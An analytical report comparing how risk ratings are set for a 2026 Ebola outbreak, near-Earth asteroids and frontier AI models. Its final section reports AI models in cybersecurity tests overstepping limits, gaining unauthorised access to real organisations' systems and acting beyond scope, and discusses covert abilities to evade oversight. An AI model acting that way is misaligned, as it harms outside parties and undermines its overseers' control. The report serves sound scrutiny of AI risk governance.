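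*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four possible earlier warnings, all reports of illness resembling viral haemorrhagic fever in the DRC and neighbouring countries in March and April. A surveillance programme called BEACON had collected them from public sources. One, from 9 March, was a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the province next to Ituri, whose laboratory results remained unresolved. Another came from Kasaï, hundreds of kilometres away. Such reports are common in the region, and the symptoms do not prove that any of these patients had Bundibugyo virus. The reports would have justified testing for more than one Ebola species, but not declaring a PHEIC.

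All of this could have happened without the DRC hiding anything. Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, the standard test was wrong for this virus, and fighting in Ituri made it hard for investigators to move around. Reza Khabook, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, also blames cuts in American aid, which ended the jobs of thousands of community health workers who had helped spot outbreaks. His explanation is plausible, but he does not show that these workers would have caught this outbreak.

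In this case, the state's control of the first evidence mattered because its health system was too weak to produce that evidence. An international rater with no stake in the outcome depended on a provincial laboratory just as much as the government did. Discussions of state control usually focus instead on the opportunity for concealment.

### What happened after the declaration

The early declaration did not contain the epidemic in the DRC. Confirmed cases there rose from 33 to 105 in the six days to 24 May, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), though some of that increase came from testing people who were already ill. Later counts leave no doubt about the growth:

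| Date in 2026 | Cases in the DRC | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 confirmed, 246 suspected | 80 suspected |
| 26 August | 5,794 confirmed | 2,786 |
| 17 November | More than 11,000 | More than 5,400 |
| 2 December | 12,550 confirmed | 6,209 |

Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration as the DRC, but when the committee met again in August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had found its first patients soon after they arrived and could trace their contacts. In the DRC, the virus had been spreading for months in a conflict zone before it was detected. By December, health workers there were following up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, below the target of 95%, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The infectious-disease society ESCMID noted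 in *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* that many patients had no link to any known chain of infection, so even perfect follow-up of known contacts would have missed them.

The outcome does not show that the declaration was a mistake or a false alarm. The epidemic might have been even larger without it, though nobody can know. A PHEIC brings attention and advice but gives WHO no power to isolate patients or stop a war. In this case, Tedros also released $3.4 million from WHO's emergency fund.

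Governments believed WHO's warning, but some rejected its advice that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. Within days the United States banned entry to travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. WHO's declaration reported no confirmed cases in South Sudan. Khabook argues that blanket restrictions like these may breach the IHR, which require such measures to have a scientific basis and to be no more restrictive than necessary. The restrictions may also discourage states from reporting the next outbreak.

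WHO attached more detailed ratings to its recommendations of 22 May. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as "very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and the surrounding region, and "low" for the rest of the world. A government in Canada could learn much more from these ratings than from the PHEIC itself, which is either declared or not. However, the ratings receive less publicity than the declaration and have no legal definition in the IHR.

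The new upper level has added little so far. In August, with thousands of confirmed cases, Tedros again decided that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. This fits the definition, since it requires actual or likely spread to and within multiple states and almost all the cases were in one country. But the two levels would mislead a reader who took them as steps of severity, because the official level was the same in early December, after more than 6,000 confirmed deaths, as in May, after 80 suspected deaths.

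## Why are asteroid ratings so rarely disputed?

Arguments over an asteroid's level on the Torino scale are rare and short. Unlike the WHO, astronomers do not depend on a state for their evidence, and three centres now calculate impact risk from the same public data. But no state controlled the evidence about the asteroid 1997 XF11 either, and astronomers still argued about it publicly, with international press coverage, in 1998, a year before they adopted the scale.

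### The 1998 alarm

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028. He added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". The Center collects and distributes asteroid observations from around the world. The story made headlines worldwide the next day.

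Marsden had not checked the result with other institutions. Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, wrote that Marsden held new observations for a month before releasing them, so nobody else could repeat his calculation on the full data. Colleagues persuaded him to release the rest within hours of the announcement. Hours after that release, astronomers in California and Finland found that the chance of an impact was essentially zero. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced a "zero probability" on 12 March, while Marsden was still giving interviews.

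Marsden's warning was not based on a calculated probability. *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* describes his wording as "largely subjective" and says that JPL scientists got the right answer within an hour of attempting the first formal calculation.

Marsden (1999) defended his announcement in *1997 XF11*, arguing that the publicity had quickly turned up images from 1990 that settled the asteroid's orbit. He also calculated that, without those images, an impact in 2037 or 2040 would have been possible, with a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000. But his announcement concerned 2028, and he now accepted that a collision that year would have needed highly unusual circumstances, such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid. Chapman pointed out that Marsden could have telephoned a few people to ask for old images.

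JPL's Paul Chodas told Sawyer, in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, that many astronomers wanted to see the data before the public did next time. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) set up a confidential technical review for impact predictions, and in April 1999 its reviewers checked a paper on another asteroid, 1999 AN10. The review soon became largely unnecessary because, from 2002, JPL and a group in Pisa each ran software that scanned for impacts over the next 90 to 100 years. *Working Group on Near Earth Objects* describes the resulting checks as "automatic and practically instantaneous". The two groups posted their results online but agreed to verify the most serious cases before posting them.

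The Torino scale replaced vague wording about impact risk with defined levels. ESA, the European Space Agency, presented it in 1999 as an attempt to communicate the odds better after the embarrassments over the asteroids 1997 XF11 and 1999 AN10. An astronomer who would once have written "not entirely out of the question" now had to calculate a probability and read a level off a chart.

### From observations to a level

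Observers use telescopes to measure an asteroid's position against the background stars and send the measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which publishes them. An analyst then fits an orbit by finding the path that minimises the squared differences between predicted and measured positions, giving more weight to more precise measurements.

Many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost equally well. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each fits.

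The next step is to estimate the energy of an impact, which requires a size. Astronomers usually infer the size from the asteroid's absolute magnitude H, a measure of its intrinsic brightness, and its albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects:

diameter in km = (1,329 / √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

A small, reflective asteroid and a large, dark one can look the same through an optical telescope. For an asteroid with an absolute magnitude (H) of 23.9, an albedo of 0.25 gives a diameter of 44 metres, and an albedo of 0.05 gives 99 metres. The impact energy is calculated from the diameter, an assumed density and the impact speed.

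The probability and energy together fix the level on the published chart. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. The rater has no discretion at this last step, but analysts have some earlier, when they decide how much weight to give each observation and which ones to reject as errors. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) proposes a way to revise the weights and uses it to recalculate the impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

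### The rating of 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth. Three centres calculated the risk that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032: JPL's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), ESA's coordination centre and NEODyS in Italy. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), the official review, is the fullest account of what followed. Its author, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 experts and reviewed about 900 emails.

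| Date | NASA (CNEOS) | ESA | NEODyS | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | About 0.05% | About 0.05% | 0 at NASA, 1 at the others |
| About 21 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 1 |
| 27 January | Above 1% | Above 1% | Above 1% | 3 |
| 29 January (formal notice) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3 |
| 24 February (final notice) | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 |

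The centres disagreed about the level on the first day, when their probabilities were within 20% of one another. The figures from ESA and NEODyS were just above the line between Levels 0 and 1, and NASA's was just below it. NASA's rating rose to Level 1 on 29 December because of new observations. In late January, ESA's estimate was almost twice NASA's, but all three centres' figures were below 1%, so the level was still 1 for each. A reader who saw only the levels would have thought the centres were further apart in December than in January.

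ESA's estimate of the impact probability was then just under 1%, the threshold for Level 3 and for international notifications. Analysts from the three centres met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted observations, rejected outliers and handled timing errors. According to Farnocchia in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable but that 1% "should be crossed at the same time". All three centres' estimates crossed 1% on 27 January.

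The simultaneous move to Level 3 was therefore partly arranged, so it is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. The centres kept their own methods, and neither account shows that one of them held back a result above 1%. Any delay would have lasted a few days at most, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. The same arrangement could do more harm if an impact were only a few weeks away.

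Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a NASA-coordinated collaboration of observers and modellers, issued the formal notice. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% probability of impact, a size of 40–90 metres and possible blast damage up to 50 km away. It did not mention the Torino level, because IAWN has its own threshold, a probability above 1% for any object larger than about 10 metres. The United Nations passed the notice to its member states, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

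The impact probability peaked on 18 February and fell sharply within a week, as larger telescopes took over observations of the fading asteroid. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) puts it at 0.004% (1 in 26,000). The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again a year later, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) excludes any impact with Earth for the next 100 years.

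### Why the probability rose before it fell

Suppose the asteroid's possible positions when it reaches Earth's neighbourhood form a line 1,000,000 km long. Every point is equally likely, and Earth covers 13,000 km of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. New observations rule out the ends of the line and shorten it to 600,000 km. If Earth is still on the line, it now takes up a larger share, and the chance rises to 2.2%.

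The Webb data put 2024 YR4 about 280,000 km from Earth along the real version of this line. If the line is centred on that position, Earth stays on it until the line shrinks to about 560,000 km, when the chance of impact reaches 2.3%. If the line shrinks further, Earth is no longer on it and the chance drops to zero. If the asteroid had been heading for Earth, the chance would have kept rising to 100%.

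In reality, the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the line than at the ends, and the middle shifts as observations arrive, so the probability can peak higher or lower than in this example. The rise and fall is still common enough that ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) called it expected. The public also sees a biased sample, because an asteroid whose probability falls straight away never makes the news.

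Raters who know about this pattern need not start at a higher level, because a probability of 1.3% already allows for what later observations may show. If it is accurate, about 13 in every 1,000 such cases end in an impact. In the other 987, the probability falls to zero, in most of them perhaps after rising further. So neither Level 1 in early January nor Level 3 later was a mistake.

### Five reasons for agreement

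Nobody owns an asteroid, which removes the most obvious reason to keep its rating low. But this cannot be enough to prevent a dispute, because people disputed the hazard from asteroid 1997 XF11.

Access to data made a clear difference in 1998, when other astronomers corrected Marsden within hours of seeing his data. For 2024 YR4, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations from 63 stations, in a free public database. Open data also limited what NASA could control. On 29 January Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked some outside organisations to align their messages with NASA's and said it was premature to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. An amateur posted one anyway, and Borzych judged it fairly accurate for the time. A newspaper then redrew the map to include several countries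 the original had left out.

Open data does little if nobody uses it. According to Chapman, observations that Marsden had released by late December 1997 already practically ruled out an impact, but nobody had done the calculation. The three centres now do this calculation routinely for every new object. They also back each other up. When wildfires forced JPL to shut down its servers in January 2025, NASA's analysts worked from other states, and the European centres kept running. Japan's space agency used its own software and got similar, slightly lower probabilities throughout.

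The fixed chart ends arguments about wording, but astronomers who agree on a level are partly agreeing to use the same convention. A second, more technical scale, the Palermo scale, compares a possible impact with the average risk from objects of that size or larger over the time remaining. A score of zero equals that background risk, and each whole step is a factor of ten. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) gives 2024 YR4 a value of −0.43, or about 37% of the background risk. The asteroid 2002 NT7 had reached +0.18, about 1.5 times the background, yet its Torino level was only 1. The two scales rank these asteroids in opposite orders, though both rankings are calculated correctly.

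Finally, little depends on the level. Level 3 brought notifications, press coverage and time on large telescopes, but it did not oblige anyone to evacuate a city or build a spacecraft. The closest thing to an obligation was a guideline that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of national space agencies, should start planning missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably met all three conditions, but on 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend missions and that it would look again around the end of April, by which time the threat had gone.

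The system has not yet had to produce a rating that would seriously harm someone's interests. If the probability had stayed at 10% when the asteroid faded from view, the countries on its possible path, which ran from northern South America across Africa to South Asia, might have wanted a say in how the centres weighted their observations. The comparison with 1998 is evidence that open data and routine calculation contribute to agreement, because those are what changed. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of low stakes, because the stakes were low both times.

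Disputes are also rare because there have been few ratings to dispute. Between 1999 and February 2025, about 60 objects reached Level 1, and only three went higher: 2004 VD17 at Level 2, 2024 YR4 at Level 3 and Apophis at Level 4. All of the earlier ones had dropped to zero, as 2024 YR4 soon did. Critics have mostly objected to the scale itself. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, Benny Peiser argued that the Torino and Palermo scales had failed to solve the communication problem, because people need to know how reliable the observations are. A Torino rating of 1 doesn't show whether it is based on two nights of data or two months.

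### Shared errors and missing ratings

Because the three centres use the same observations, a wrong position from a respected observatory can shift all their estimates in the same direction. Astronomers searching old images for 2024 YR4 received one suggested sighting from 2018, but rejected it because the asteroid would have been far too faint for the telescope to detect. If they had accepted it, all three probabilities might have been wrong. Observers guard against such errors by having two or three telescopes cover each period, so that they can detect one station's bias by comparing it with the others.

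Size is a larger source of error. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so the official range of 40–90 metres for 2024 YR4 allowed an elevenfold difference in energy. The range also extended to both sides of the 50-metre guideline for planning missions. Observations by the Webb telescope narrowed it to 60 ± 7 metres only in March 2025, after the threat had passed. The sizes of most objects on ESA's public list of possible impactors are still estimated from brightness.

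The level also depends on which instruments happen to observe the object. Radar measures distance very precisely, but the Goldstone radar in California could reach 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, when the rating was just rising to Level 1 and the radar's operators had not heard of the asteroid. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have brought the level down to 0 early on, so its loss is part of the reason the rating stayed at Level 3 for about four weeks.

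Some hazards get no rating. The scale does not cover impacts more than 100 years away or impacts on the Moon. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 rose to 4.3% after the threat to Earth had ended, and debris from such an impact could have endangered satellites. The Webb observations of February 2026 ruled out that impact. Undiscovered asteroids also have no rating, and 2024 YR4 was already moving away from Earth when astronomers first saw it.

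### The raters' own interests

Many of the astronomers who rate asteroids work for programmes that exist because of the hazard. NASA funds one of the three rating centres, the Minor Planet Center and the telescope that found 2024 YR4, and it coordinates IAWN. A frightening asteroid helps such programmes argue for larger budgets. Borzych's review concluded that the response was a success and that NASA's planetary defence office could use more staff. Both conclusions may be right, but the office's own officers commissioned the review, so it is not independent evidence for either.

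The agencies' conduct in January 2025 does not suggest that they exaggerated the risk. NASA made few public statements at first because it expected the probability to fall, and ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. If an agency inflated a probability, two other centres would publish lower ones. Any incentive to exaggerate is more likely to affect how much publicity an agency seeks than the rating it assigns, because other centres do not check its publicity.

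NASA's control over its message slowed the release of information, because web statements needed approval from higher up in the agency. ESA published more information somewhat earlier, which led a few outlets to think that NASA wasn't engaged. Borzych estimated that trying to present a unified account delayed information by no more than a few days. CNEOS suggested approving basic facts in advance, including the current probability and Torino level, so that staff could publish them at once.

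### Since 2024 YR4

In April 2025 an asteroid about 100 metres across, 2025 FA22, reached Level 1 with an impact probability of about 1 in 8,300, then fell back to Level 0 within days. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier images of asteroid 2024 YR4, still listed 2025 FA22 as the latest Level 1 object in March 2026. The scale seems not to have changed since astronomers reworded it in 2005. In August 2026 CNEOS used it for an invented asteroid in a training exercise, *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario Epoch 1*. The asteroid moved from Level 0 to Level 1 when its impact probability reached 0.1%.

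Level 1 ratings will probably become more common. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. Experts' estimates to Borzych ranged from several additional Level 1 objects a year to one a month, though the new telescopes may also rule out many impacts sooner. The calculations are automatic, but few people can check the difficult cases. During the holidays and the January fires, one analyst, Davide Farnocchia, did much of NASA's work on 2024 YR4 from his home in Idaho.

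## How do AI developers grade the danger of their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for rating the danger of their own models, and all three policies give the developer nearly all control over the result. Three centres can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from the same public observations, but nobody outside an AI company has comparable evidence about an unreleased model.

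### Procedures at three companies

Capability thresholds concern only what a model could do, but Anthropic also rates the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts assess the models and draft a risk report. Other staff criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

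The people at Anthropic who approve the report inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, only after approving it. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model at the High or Critical level. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but senior leadership makes the final decision. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework omits the details of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell from it what result would count as High. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal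 duties in California and the EU, but kept the framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

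| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | The company | The company |
| Testing the model | Own staff, with some outside tests | Own staff, with some outside tests | Own staff, with some outside tests |
| Advising | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group (internal) | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
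| Deciding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership | Internal governance body |
| Publishing | Risk report every three to six months, plus documents issued with new models | Documents issued with new models | Documents issued with new models |

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a low self-assigned rating removes the duty to have an outsider check it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases, but the trust had not done so for the August report. METR did review parts of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026)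 states that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

The policy creates some internal checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the ratings were right. The policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

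### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models as they stood on 15 July. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated all of these risks "low".

Anthropic calls a model misaligned when something in its processing could affect its output and would strike a reasonable, fully informed person as unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it on. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic fears that a model working inside an AI company or a government could deliberately do damage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, including poor work on safety research and interference with government decisions.

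It breaks the risk down as follows:

expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues about these terms in words for each form that misalignment might take:

| Form of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
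| Unknown and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Much of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to work against the company's oversight without leaving signs. If the models cannot hide misalignment, the absence of signs is good evidence that they are not misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

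Anthropic gives four reasons for considering unknown, widespread misalignment very unlikely. It found none in earlier models. Its experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave suggest that such misalignment would be hard to miss. Its normal training methods are unlikely to produce it, and its tests of the current models found none. Anthropic judges that each reason alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

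Suppose that widespread misalignment starts at even odds and that each of the four reasons against it cuts the odds to a third. Together they cut the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%, so four modest arguments can make a strong one. But two of the reasons, the evidence from earlier models and from current tests, are useful only if the models cannot hide their abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can, and that those two reasons are then worthless. The other two reasons alone would leave a 10% probability of misalignment. The overall probability becomes about 2.1%, and nearly half of it comes from the possibility of hidden abilities.

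Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that "very low" would have been inconsistent. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium", and he knew of no strict definition that separates the ratings on Anthropic's scale. INES has a numerical range for large releases and the Torino scale has a chart, so an outsider with the measurements can check the level. Two people using Anthropic's scale could agree on the facts and still choose different ratings.

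### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's description of misalignment risk changed over ten months:

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Those covered by the first full risk report | "Very low" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" |

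*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) gave the October rating as practice for later reports. In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same two-word label, so anyone who saw only the label would have missed the increase. Anthropic also admitted to process errors that it would consider unacceptable for more capable models.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the rating's change to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the stated reason was "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

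On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its own tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another case. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

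Anthropic raised its self-assigned rating and published the higher rating only ten days after AISI's report, before it had reviewed AISI's transcripts. It published its findings in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Other evidence went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, before Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked the set of records that contained the incident. Staff found those records in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. Anthropic therefore could not consider the January incident in its February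 rating, though that incident alone might not have changed the rating.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report with internal messages, documents and code. The comparison took 24 minutes. The review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It criticized one section for being more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The review also called the misalignment section candid, but this is weak evidence because Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. The criticisms are more useful because Anthropic had no obvious interest in publishing them.

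### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The system did not record what the filters would have flagged.

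Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' side of those exchanges for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little damage, if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

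The February risk report had not included the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic therefore raised its rating of the weapons risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. An outside tip in April had already exposed another such problem. A few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks.

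Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, since outsiders had little chance of finding the gap, and a reviewer who worked only from the February text would have missed it. But the correction was late. Anthropic's own systems contained the facts in February, though the people who wrote the rating may not have known them. The under-rating is clearer from April, when Anthropic closed the gap and so presumably knew about it, but left the public rating at "very low" for another four months.

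The policy may have contributed to the delay. It requires extra assessments between scheduled risk reports only when Anthropic has a new model that is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. Discovering that an existing rating was too low does not trigger an extra assessment. When Anthropic departs from the safeguards it has described, it generally reports this in the next scheduled report, which can be up to six months away.

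It is hard to judge how much the correction from "very low" to "low" means. Mowshowitz reports some of the numbers behind Anthropic's rating for new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that a finished weapon would then cause an outbreak, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance per decade of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group, and between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 for ten groups, which matches the totals Mowshowitz gives.

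The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so several different words could describe risks within it. Even a "low" probability can mean a very large expected loss. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a new biological weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the expected loss from such a weapon would be about twice that from the COVID-sized event. Mowshowitz thought several of the estimates were too low, and pointed out that an attempt's chance of success depends on how much AI helps.

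### Models rated high as a precaution

Developers have also rated models higher than their evidence strictly required. Anthropic's earlier policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.

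OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described how it was preparing stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for its user, as High, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

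Both companies raised the rating because they could not show that the model was below the threshold. In 2011, by contrast, the official responsible at Japan's nuclear regulator kept Fukushima's rating down until he had evidence that met the criterion for a higher one.

In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was assuming its new models could reach the "High" risk level and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

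Developers therefore do not always choose the lowest level they can defend. But a high capability rating can be good publicity, because it implies the model is powerful. OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" four months before OpenAI issued its warning about Astra.

A developer benefits if people believe that its models are extremely capable and that it has the danger under control. Anthropic's August report gives that impression by describing an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and rating every risk "low". An accurate report could give the same impression, so this does not prove bias. But because the developer benefits from appearing capable, precautionary capability ratings are weak evidence of how honestly it rates the remaining risk. Anthropic's admission about the biological filters is stronger evidence, because it did not promote any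 ability and made the company look less competent.

The precautionary ratings in 2025 also did not stop either company from releasing its model, because the safeguards were ready. They show how developers act when caution does not delay a release. A rating that would have delayed a major release would be a harder test of their willingness to be cautious.

### Limits of the tests

Even a rater with no stake in the result would find these models hard to measure. When a model completes a task, it shows the least it can do. To find the upper limit of its ability, testers need tasks that it cannot do. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated, and a more capable model cannot score much higher.

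METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes in more open-ended work and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. An outside rater whose tests cannot establish a model's upper limit therefore depends more on what the developer chooses to share.

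Anthropic has the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI makes two years of normal progress in one year and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed of progress would make it 81-fold.

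In August Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold. But it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to a Benzinga story republished by Webull. METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

A rater could describe Model 2 as a large advance or a small one, depending on which of Anthropic's remaining measures they used. In one test, CoBench, models try to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. But on the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a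 gap that Mowshowitz equates with roughly a month of progress.

Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes suitable instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. The chance of seeing at least one success rises to 65% with ten attempts and to more than 99% with 50. Even an independent rater will therefore tend to underestimate a model's danger if the rater has little time or computing power.

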